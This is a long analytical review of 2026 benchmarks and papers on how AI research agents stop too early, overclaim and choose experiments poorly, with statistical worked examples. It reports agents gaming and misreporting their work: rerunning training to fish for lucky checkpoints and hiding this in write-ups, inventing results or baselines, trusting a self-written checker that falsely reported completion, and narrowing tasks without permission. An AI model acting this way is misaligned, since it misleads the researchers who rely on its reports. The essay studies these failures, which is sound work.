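In the running example, suppose the change truly improves accuracy by 1 point. An agent runs *n* pairs and drops the change if the average gain is zero or less. The average has a standard error of 2/√*n*, so the agent drops this real improvement with probability Φ(−√*n*/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. A stricter agent that drops any change that fails a 5% significance test for a gain would drop the improvement with probability Φ(1.645 − √*n*/2).

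| Pairs run | Real improvement averages zero or less | Real improvement is not significant | Probability of a real effect after an average of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 87% | 47% |
| 3 | 19% | 78% | 41% |
| 5 | 13% | 70% | 35% |
| 10 | 6% | 53% | 22% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 20% | 4% |

An agent that runs three pairs and requires statistical significance will discard 78% of real improvements. Even if the three pairs average zero, the probability that the change works falls only from 50% to 41%. The 95% confidence interval is then plus or minus 2.3 points, so the data can't rule out an effect twice as large as the one the agent was looking for. It takes 24 pairs averaging zero to bring the probability down to 5%.

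Several weak failures in a row are also little evidence that none of the ideas works. Suppose an agent tests six independent ideas, each with a 50% chance of working, runs three pairs on each and finds nothing significant. The probability that at least one idea works falls only from 98% to 97%. If each idea had a 10% chance, it would fall from 47% to 41%. These figures don't apply directly to the detector agent, whose six experiments were not three-pair training comparisons, but it also based its conclusion on six small failures.

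Running more pairs helps only if the experiment can reveal the effect. Suppose the agent tests the change on a toy dataset, where it adds only 0.25 points. After 100 pairs with that average, the agent puts the probability of a real effect at about 0.2%. It then drops a change that would have added a full point on the data its user cares about. Small or artificial data can therefore do more damage than too few runs, because the agent ends up confident in a wrong conclusion.

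Starting with small tests is still sensible, because an agent with 50 ideas and enough money for 100 pairs has no alternative. But a weak result should only move an idea down the list. If the agent reaches the end with half its budget left, it can go back and test the best ideas it passed over.

### True hypotheses and easy ones

An agent can end an inquiry too early by giving up on a true hypothesis or by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Better experiments would correct the first mistake but may not correct the second, since an agent can have excellent evidence for its answer to the easier question and still not have answered the original one.

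The two runs with Claude Opus 4.8 seem to differ in this respect. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the detector agent rejected do fail. The agent was therefore probably right to drop them, and its mistake was to conclude that nothing else could work. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent failed to produce the wider changes in behaviour it was looking for largely because its training dataset was small and hand-written. Its original hypothesis may well have been true.

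Researchers can more easily recognise a wrongly rejected idea when they already know it works. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code of five papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent the central idea of the missing method. On a task about training simulated robots, the agent described the idea correctly, but its code never produced the artificial training data the method depends on. The agent's version scored 71, while the published version scored 4,101. Anyone who judged the method by the agent's score alone would have rejected a method that works.

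Agents also inferred failure from results that contained no evidence. In another run on the same task, the agent started three training jobs and found their logs empty. It concluded that the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

The agents in *ResearchGym* settled for easy approaches too. Once they had something that ran, they tended to keep patching it rather than try alternatives, which Garikaparthi and colleagues call "impatience and premature convergence". On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, more than 20 runs all used variations on one method. For a task on materials-science texts, the published solution involved collecting thousands of documents, but the agents always wrote pattern-matching rules. Extending the best run on each task by 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, because most of the extra time went on retries.

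Those models are now old. In its best run, the agent beat the published method on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. It kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating itself.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that worked on six physics problems and was scored on its average improvement over published results. After four attempts, it had beaten the published results on four problems, but a score of −12.1 on another lowered the average. In its log, the agent correctly identified that problem as the dominant one. It made one more attempt at it, decided that the data were too limited, and spent its remaining effort raising its score from 0.38 to 0.79 on a problem where it was already ahead.

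That raised the average by about 0.07. Matching the published result on the hard problem would have raised it by about 2. If both took the same amount of work, another attempt at the hard problem had the higher expected gain unless its chance of success was below roughly 3%. The agent may have been right that the data were limited, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that the chance of success was that low.

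### Fifteen open problems

The largest test of this kind on recent models is *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no deadline. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

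An integrity check rejected 114 of the 135 papers regardless of their scientific quality, most often because the paper did not match its code. Only three models passed the check at all: GPT-6 Astra on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.

The score of zero makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were. A submission had to satisfy every item on a long checklist. 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed the scientific targets. If meeting 90% of the items in the scientists' success conditions had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded on 4 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 each. GPT-6 Astra also judged the whole benchmark, so its lead over the other models should be treated with some caution.

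The researchers' audit of 64 trajectories, mentioned earlier, counted three recurring faults:

| Behaviour | Submissions, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Accepting limited checks as proof that the work was complete | 58 |
| Recognising an unmet requirement but not going back to fix it | 34 |
| Reducing the scope of the task without permission | 21 |

The researchers drew this sample from 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce on 15 problems. It is therefore unclear how well the audit covers the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

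Lenient checking directly affected when the agents stopped. Each agent had up to five retries and began each one by assessing its own work. Once it judged the submission complete, the retries ended, so an agent that checked its work too leniently could leave retries unused.

Claude Fable 5 ended an inquiry too early because it relied on a faulty completion checker. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the script instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs had finished, even though the agent had never run four of the planned experiments. The agent continued to trust this checker in later reviews.

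GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat an older one on part of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. After substantial efforts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method had missed its main target and did worse on all three materials used as a further test. It then wrote the paper. Reporting the failure was honest, and stopping to report it would have been right at some point, but the agent had no deadline and could have tried a different approach.

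When the researchers compared each agent's runs on different problems, running time had almost no relation to the share of conditions met. Harder problems may take longer, which could hide a benefit from extra work. But the finding agrees with the result in *ResearchGym*, where another 12 hours did not help.

### How often agents stop early

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* comes closest to counting how often agents end an inquiry too early. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks drawn from published research, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge read the code, logs and reports and sorted the faults it found into 45 types.

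One type of fault is "premature termination", which the paper defines narrowly as giving up or raising an error at the first sign of trouble in running an experiment. This type and two related ones, endlessly tuning minor settings and persisting with a dead end, together account for only about 390 of the 12,712 faults, or 3%, so outright quitting seems fairly rare.

A less obvious early stop is much more common. In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent found a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and submitted the work without fixing the flaw. If the agent still had the resources to fix it, it stopped too early, even if the report looked complete. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting energy use with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. Retraining the network or adding one line of code for a better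 comparison would have addressed the problem, but the agent did neither.

These counts are rough. The judge was instructed to cover 25 to 40 issues in each run, which probably encouraged it to report minor ones. All runs also had fixed limits on time and tokens. Some agents may have stopped because they were running out of one or the other, but the paper does not compare the faults with how much of either remained. The paper attributes the faults to the models rather than the harnesses because every combination showed the same ones. But six of the eight combinations used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so this evidence can't show which was responsible.

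Experts have read individual runs by the newest models, but there is no comparable count for them. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to explain puzzling observations by experimenting, mostly on scientific simulators. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% for predicting new data, almost matching the 48.8% for human scientists' best explanations so far. But the models' explanations supported only 42.4% and 29.4%, respectively, of the scientific insights that experts were looking for, compared with 69.7% for the human explanations.

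Experts who read the experiment logs found that both models sometimes did not run an obvious next experiment. In a study of a simulated fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one result was an artefact of the simulation but did not test this by changing the relevant setting. GPT-6 Astra measured how the reactor responded to differences in temperature and density but never explored whether a different kind of turbulence would improve its performance.

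Some experiments were not worth running. While studying a simulated worm, Claude Fable 5.1 skipped the full-body simulation because each simulated millisecond took 25 seconds to run. At that rate, the whole four hours would have produced about 0.6 seconds of movement. An expert who sees only that the experiment is missing could easily mistake this sensible decision for impatience.

On another worm problem, GPT-6 Astra based its report on two simulations and stated that "No navigation mechanism has been established". Two simulations seem few for a four-hour budget, so the agent may well have stopped too soon. But it listed the definitions and measurements it would need to go further, which would at least give a scientist taking over a place to begin. Claude Fable 5.1, on the same problem, gave a detailed account of how the worm steers, although it noted in its log that it had not examined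 a true left-right steering signal.

An agent may sometimes stop early because of what it counts as finished. On two problems, Geng and colleagues explicitly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to find a mechanism that was useful for future exploration as well as accurate, without telling it which insights to look for. The contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 10.0 percentage points on one problem and 7.9 on the other.

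## Conclusions stronger than the experiments behind them

An agent can stop at a sensible point and still claim too much. If its budget runs out after 16 pairs with an average gain of 0.85 points and it writes that the change "improves accuracy by 0.85 points", it leaves out the one-in-five chance that the change does nothing. Further experiments can make overclaiming easier, because they give the agent more lucky results to choose from.

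### Reruns presented as progress

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to improve post-training, the training that a language model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither had seen the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

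Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains outside the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described mechanisms that did little in detail, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

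Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reader could check every sentence, find almost nothing false, and still believe the agents had succeeded.

A single task can't show how common this is, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. But newer models also wrote misleading reports on the same task. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, and did not mention SDPO in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

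### The best of twenty useless changes

Suppose an agent tests 20 changes that have no effect, using one pair of runs for each. The difference in accuracy within a pair has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best change will appear to improve accuracy by 2 × 1.87, or about 3.7 points, on average.

| Useless changes tested | Average best result, one pair each | Average best result, four pairs each |
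|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

An agent with correct code and an accurate log can still reach a false conclusion if it runs many comparisons and reports only the largest result. If the true effect is zero, repeating the winning comparison will show a difference of zero on average.

Running fresh pairs on the winner is also the remedy that takes the fewest runs. To bring the average best result down to 1 point, the agent would have to run 14 pairs on each of the 20 changes, or 280 in total. If it instead runs one pair on each change and then 16 new pairs on the winner alone, it needs only 36, and the average of the new pairs will be within a point of zero 95% of the time.

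Even if one of the 20 changes really does add a point, it will have the best result only about 12% of the time, so the agent will usually pick a useless one. If the agent starts from the realistic assumption that one change in twenty works, Bayes' rule gives a change only about an 11% chance of being real after a single pair shows +3.7 points. An agent that assumed even odds for every change would calculate 69%.

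A lucky result does further damage if the agent keeps it as the score to beat. A later change that truly adds a point has only about a 9% chance of beating a recorded best of 3.7 in a single pair. The agent therefore keeps a useless change and rejects most of the real improvements that follow.

### Checking claims against the log

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' claimed improvements were real. Its method, OEB, reads the log of a run without access to the final score or a correct answer. A language model goes through the log five steps at a time and makes separate notes of the agent's actions, such as running a test or changing a design, and its statements, including beliefs, predictions, questions and untested assumptions. Each note must quote the log exactly, and a program discards any note whose quotation it can't find.

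The language model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a given test bears on a given prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. The program uses these answers to link statements to actions in a graph. Every statement starts as untested, and only the result of an executed action can support or contradict it. If an agent writes "this confirms the hypothesis" without having run a test of the hypothesis, the statement stays untested.

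Most scores are the share of opportunities the agent took. For example, every experiment is an opportunity to draw a conclusion from the result. In one run, 30 of the 62 experiments led to a conclusion that the agent did not later withdraw.

Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks from three benchmarks. In 91 runs, agents post-trained a small language model. In 20 they optimised chip designs, and in 8 they tried to break a record for training a small model quickly. The graph shows whether a claim has a test behind it, but the test may have been lucky. For 10 of the chip runs and 6 of the training-speed runs, however, the benchmark had also logged each experiment's real result. Shi and colleagues counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run:

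| What the agent concluded | Training speed: really improved | Training speed: later experiment built on it | Chip design: really improved | Chip design: later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change helped | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| The change did not help | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing stated | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

On the training-speed task, experiments that agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than those they called failures, but about five in six claimed improvements were still false. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. On chip design, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those they said nothing about.

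These errors affected what the agents did next. Of 324 follow-up experiments on the training-speed task, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. Some of that work may not have been wasted, because an experiment that starts from a useless change can still lead to something useful. But the agents were choosing their direction partly based on noise. They often had time to check their results, since the median chip-design run stopped after using 19% of its time budget.

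The figures of 16% and 29% come from 460 experiments in only 16 of the 119 runs. The standard was also strict, since it counted a change as a false win if it improved on the version it modified but not on the run's best result. The agent may have meant only the smaller claim. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it on the training-speed task, where the noise was so large.

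OEB's other scores seem fairly reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between two scores of the same log was 0.04 when the same model gave both and 0.08 when different models did. OEB also flagged 10 of the 11 post-training runs in which the benchmark's own auditors had found cheating. It flagged 13 others, but it covers more kinds of cheating than the auditors, who had looked only for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely cheated. In three of their four cases, they reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score, much as the agents in Epoch AI's test had.

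### Evidence the agent does not use

Noise can lead an agent to believe a lucky result, but some agents also reach conclusions without using the results they have. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution.

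To study the reasoning, they took a sample of runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and then link the steps that depended on each other. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to any test. Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of runs, left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. The models differed a good deal:

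| Share of runs in which the agent… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a hypothesis because of evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The first row makes the problem look worse than it is, because a run counts if it has even one unused result, so an agent that gathers more evidence is more likely to be counted. That is probably why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, has the highest figure. It is also hard to know how unusual an unused result is without the same count for human scientists.

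The 71% also doesn't show that agents usually keep refuted beliefs, because it includes runs in which nothing contradicted them, such as those where the agent's first guess was right. The last row, at 8% to 24%, is a closer measure of how often they do, but it is also a share of all runs. The rate among runs that contained a contradiction must be at least as high and is probably higher. Testing whether an agent would change its mind requires reversing the evidence during a run and observing how the agent responds.

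The labels seem sound. Three experts checked 25 of the runs and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels. But they appear to have judged mainly the labels and links the model had assigned, so the check was less likely to catch links the model missed, which can make evidence look unused.

The figure for untested hypotheses is harder to dismiss. It rose to 63% on the tasks that required the agent to work out something hidden, where testing hypotheses matters most. Giving agents the first steps of a successful run did not raise their success rates on these tasks until those steps included nearly the whole solution. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

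### From the log to the paper

An agent can strengthen its claims further when it turns its results into a paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from proposal to paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

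Trehan and Chopra use the term "overexcitement" for a recurring fault in which agents reported success when the experiments had clearly failed. The agent that evaluated the results often missed the problem. It read the summaries written during the experiments instead of the raw logs, so it relied on accounts that were already too optimistic. In one case, the system went ahead with a comparison even though its baseline performed 95% below the established level, which made the comparison meaningless.

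The exaggeration increased when Claude Code wrote up the work. It described papers as the first ever in their field and claimed "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. People then toned down the text. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human feedback makes models too eager to please, but they did not test this. Their evidence comes from four attempts with models from 2025, and they did not count how often each fault occurred. Still, having the evaluator read the raw logs is an easy precaution.

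A much larger study shows how much a paper can conceal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, using a simple harness called ResearchArena. An automated reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and the researchers checked the papers by hand:

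| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Paper did not match code or results | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Many of the mismatches were worse than overclaiming. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

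The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the manual checks, because both the reviewers and the material they saw changed between the two reviews. The first reviewer was also poor at separating accepted human papers from rejected ones, scoring them only 0.25 points higher, compared with a gap of 1.52 from human reviewers. No human-written papers went through the second review, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

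### Reports that claim too little

Codex was by far the most truthful of the three agents, but 41% of its papers rested on too few experiments. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot or feasibility study. That label is honest, and a small study can be useful, but an agent that calls every study a pilot can avoid ever answering its research question.

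Automated reviewers may encourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of automated review gave papers credit for being candid about negative results, which they say human reviewers would not count as a strength. If a reviewer gives credit for caveats, adding one takes much less work than improving the paper with another experiment. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied added caveats when their reviewer objected, but kept the same basic approach.

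An overly cautious report can harm its reader as much as an overly bold one. The agent whose 16 pairs average 0.85 points can justifiably be 80% confident that the change helps. At the earlier payoffs of ±100, adopting the change is then worth 60 on average. A team that declines the change after reading "the results are too noisy to say anything" gives up that expected gain. Reading "the change works" would have led the team to the right decision, even though that claim overstates the evidence.

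If a useless change costs 900 instead, adopting it at 80% confidence loses 100 on average. In that case the overstated report causes the loss, and the vague one does no harm. The agent often won't know which team it is writing for, so it should report the 80% and let readers apply their own costs.

The agent can also say what results would change its conclusion, which is more useful than a general warning that results may vary. Here, another 16 pairs averaging less than 0.15 points would make it more likely than not that the change has no effect.

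## Experimenting too long or on the wrong things

An agent can use its whole budget, keep an accurate log and still learn very little. Most studies that measure this gave every agent the same number of experiments, so they show more about how agents choose experiments than about how long they keep experimenting. How well an agent chooses still affects when it should stop, because another experiment is worth running only if the agent can think of a good one.

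### Sixty measurements

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, built a simulated laboratory campaign called Wellocate, in which they know the true value of everything the agent might test. A candidate is a string of four letters, one for each of four positions in a protein that a laboratory could alter. There are 160,000 candidates, and only 7% of them work at all. The agent starts from one working candidate and has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. It can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. The readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and about 15% of measurements return nothing. At the end the agent names one candidate, and that candidate's true value is the agent's score.

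The shortfall from the best possible score has two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it chose. Re-testing reduces selection loss, but each re-test uses a slot that could have gone to a new candidate.

Karim and Keon ran five models on a computer-generated set of candidates, which they call the grid, and on published data for two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. They renamed the letters in the protein data so that no model could answer from memory. For comparison, they ran a simple scripted rule that re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other slots to test untried candidates one letter away. The best candidate in each set is worth 8.76.

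| | Slots spent re-testing, grid | Exploration loss, grid | Selection loss, grid | Final pick, grid | Slots spent re-testing, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
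| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The first three models re-tested far too much. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they had measured very few. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. It explored about as well as the scripted rule, but in 78% of its grid campaigns it named a candidate it had measured only once.

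On the grid, every model scored below the scripted rule. The gap was modest, since the starting candidate was already worth 6.87 and the models improved on it by 75% to 89% as much as the rule did. Karim and Keon also chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have. The differences were much larger on GB1. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, scored slightly above the rule there, but its lead is uncertain because it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns.

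The right share of re-tests depends on the problem. On the grid, the ten best candidates differ by at most about a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading of each often puts them in the wrong order. On the proteins, the top candidates are much further apart, and the scripted rule did best with no planned re-tests at this noise level.

The running example has the same trade-off. Suppose an agent has 60 pairs of training runs and a long list of possible changes, one in ten of which truly adds a point of accuracy. It divides the pairs equally among some of the changes and adopts the one with the best average. The expected losses and the expected gain, in points, then add up to 1:

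| Changes tested | Pairs on each | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that spends all 60 pairs on one change will know almost for certain whether that change works, but most likely the change won't work. Testing anywhere from 5 to 20 changes gives nearly the same result, so the agent doesn't need the exact optimum. It could do better than any of these rows by testing many changes briefly and then concentrating on the ones that do best.

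### Why the agents repeated themselves

The three models that re-tested too much might have lost track of their results, lacked information about where to look next, or run out of new candidates worth trying. Karim and Keon tested each explanation by giving the models a different aid. A running summary of the readings and a description of how the grid was built each changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, and sometimes increased it. A list of ten untried candidates reduced the share by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1.

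On GB1, the same kind of list raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than 3 points each. Without it, they tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign. Part of the gain came from the list's ranking, which a simple statistical model produced from the agent's own readings. Still, the agents' main problem seems to have been that they came up with too few candidates.

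Some of the re-testing was probably habit. In a separate one-round test, the same three models chose four measurements after a prompt stating that readings were exact. Every new candidate was valid, so repeating a measurement avoided no risk of rejection and could add no information. Even so, 24% to 56% of their choices were repeats. When the prompt stated that readings were noisy, 62% to 95% were repeats, so the models did respond to noise, but they repeated measurements too often even without it.

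Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more confirmation, but checking only at the end would have helped little. Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns and replaced the last round with re-tests of its leading candidates. This recovered at most 23% of its selection loss, and replacing the last two rounds recovered 27%. By that point the agent had dozens of candidates with a single reading each and only a few measurements left to compare them. A harness that prompts for verification just before the final report could easily have the same problem.

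These agents had no tools and no memory beyond the record in the prompt, and most ran with little or no reasoning, so a better-equipped agent may divide its budget more sensibly.

### A year in a greenhouse

In a physical facility, a badly chosen experiment can take up scarce space for months. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents one year in a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. A crop takes 180 days, so each compartment has time for about two plantings. The agent sets six controls before planting, such as temperature and hours of artificial light. After that, it can only let the crop grow or destroy it. At the end, it recommends one set of controls, and its score is the average profit those controls earn in three years of weather it has not seen.

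Ding and Feng tested three inexpensive language models on 48 sites:

| | Profit per square metre |
|---|---|
| Standard grower's setting, no experiments | €29.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | €29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | €28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €28.02 |
| Bayesian optimisation | €33.62 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose settings that may improve on the best. This version had an advantage because it began from the grower's setting and Ding and Feng had tuned it on other sites, but that explains only part of the gap. It improved on its starting point by €4.28, while the language models improved on theirs by €1.27 to €2.65. The gap also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange through the side walls, two of the language models came much closer to Bayesian optimisation and the third did slightly better than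 it.

The agents could read sensors while the crops grew and plant idle compartments mid-season. But in 94% to 100% of runs they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so no mid-season reading could affect what they planted next. This may have made little difference to their results, because the Bayesian method used mid-season readings to choose some of its plantings and did no better than it did without those readings.

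Ding and Feng tested whether the agents had misread their evidence by having other methods make recommendations from the final records of 64 campaigns. Using the Bayesian method's recommendation step added only €0.85 on average, while the models trailed the baseline by €3.99 to €5.60. Most of the loss therefore came earlier, from where the agents started and what they chose to grow.

### Data that cannot answer the question

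Some agents collect plenty of varied data that doesn't separate one explanation from another. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to discover a formula such as A + B/C by choosing values for the variables and observing the result. The formulas had no noise, so repeating a setting gave no new information. The researchers called a step strategic if the agent changed only one variable, and non-strategic if it changed several or repeated an earlier setting. In the runs of three models that they examined, only 22% of the unguided steps were strategic. The models also returned to hypotheses they had already proposed, with a repetition rate of up to 44% for Qwen2.5-32B.

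Instructions to change one variable at a time and compare the results raised the strategic share to 92%. With this guidance, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.7%. The guided agents also had a tool that checked whether their formula was right, so better experiments may explain only part of the improvement. Changing several variables at once isn't always a mistake, since statisticians often design experiments that way. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

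In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. The agent has to work out which variables directly affect an outcome, and each observation or experiment uses up part of a fixed budget. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A will change the outcome even if A has no direct effect. To test for a direct effect, the agent must vary A while holding B fixed.

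Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first step that failed, and attributed 94.4% of errors on linear problems to experimental design. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 properly controlled data, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 when the data was uncontrolled.

The 94.4% probably overstates the role of experimental design. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observations, the agent already had enough data to identify the direct causes by statistical adjustment but never did the calculation. An agent that collects more data at that point is overexploring, and a better experiment is only one way to fix that.

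Giving the agent a budget 125 times larger let it run more experiments and raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%. Even then, it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs. It tested more variables but usually didn't hold the others fixed, which now caused most of its few remaining errors. When a separate test limited how much data the agent could buy at once, it ran controlled experiments far more often, and the share of correct answers rose from 21% to 64%.

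### Refitting one idea

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. The agent places particles, watches how they move, and may fit candidate laws to the data along the way. After up to 16 rounds, it submits one law and an explanation.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 31 archived runs from this benchmark and found two kinds of failure. Some agents submitted a law that their own data contradicted, in one case by 3.7 standard deviations. Others submitted a law that fitted all their data but was wrong, because they had tested only conditions in which the right and wrong laws make the same predictions.

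In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, one agent fitted twelve laws as its budget ran down, but its error was always more than twenty times the level expected from noise alone. He et al. then ran the agent again with a panel that it had to respond to before acting. After each experiment, the panel showed how badly the current law fit the data and what range of conditions the agent had tried. In the fourth round, the agent decided to test whether the particles differed in kind "rather than collect more redundant trajectories". Its error fell to about twice the noise level, and its explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 without the panel. He et al. call this an existence proof. They did only one run with the panel and one without, so the difference could be luck.

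A rule that forbids an agent to conclude while its law contradicts its data would catch only the first kind of failure, because in the second, all the data the agent had collected fit the wrong law.

### Can more experiments make the answer worse?

Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to agents that update badly, and a study of a simpler task than research offers some evidence that extra information can harm them. *Sophrosyne* (Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by querying a database and can inspect its tables one at a time before writing the query. The agents inspected up to 65% more tables than the correct queries needed, and some of their failed queries included irrelevant tables. A hint listing tables that were probably irrelevant raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 30.6% to 34.4%, and a perfect list raised it to 37.6%. The first gain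 was six questions out of 157. A list of irrelevant tables also reveals which ones are relevant, so the agent might have improved even if it had inspected the same number of tables.

In Wellocate, more exploration sometimes came with a worse result. When Karim and Keon let Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer, the models re-tested less and tried four to seven more candidates per campaign. Their final picks were 0.10 to 0.26 points worse, mainly because the best candidates they found were worse.

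The pilot for *SlowLab* included a simpler form of Bayesian optimisation that did not start from the grower's settings. After a simulated year of experiments, it recommended settings that earned €7.30 per square metre less than the grower's. The experiments may well have improved on the method's own starting point, but a grower who kept the original settings and ran no experiments would have earned more.

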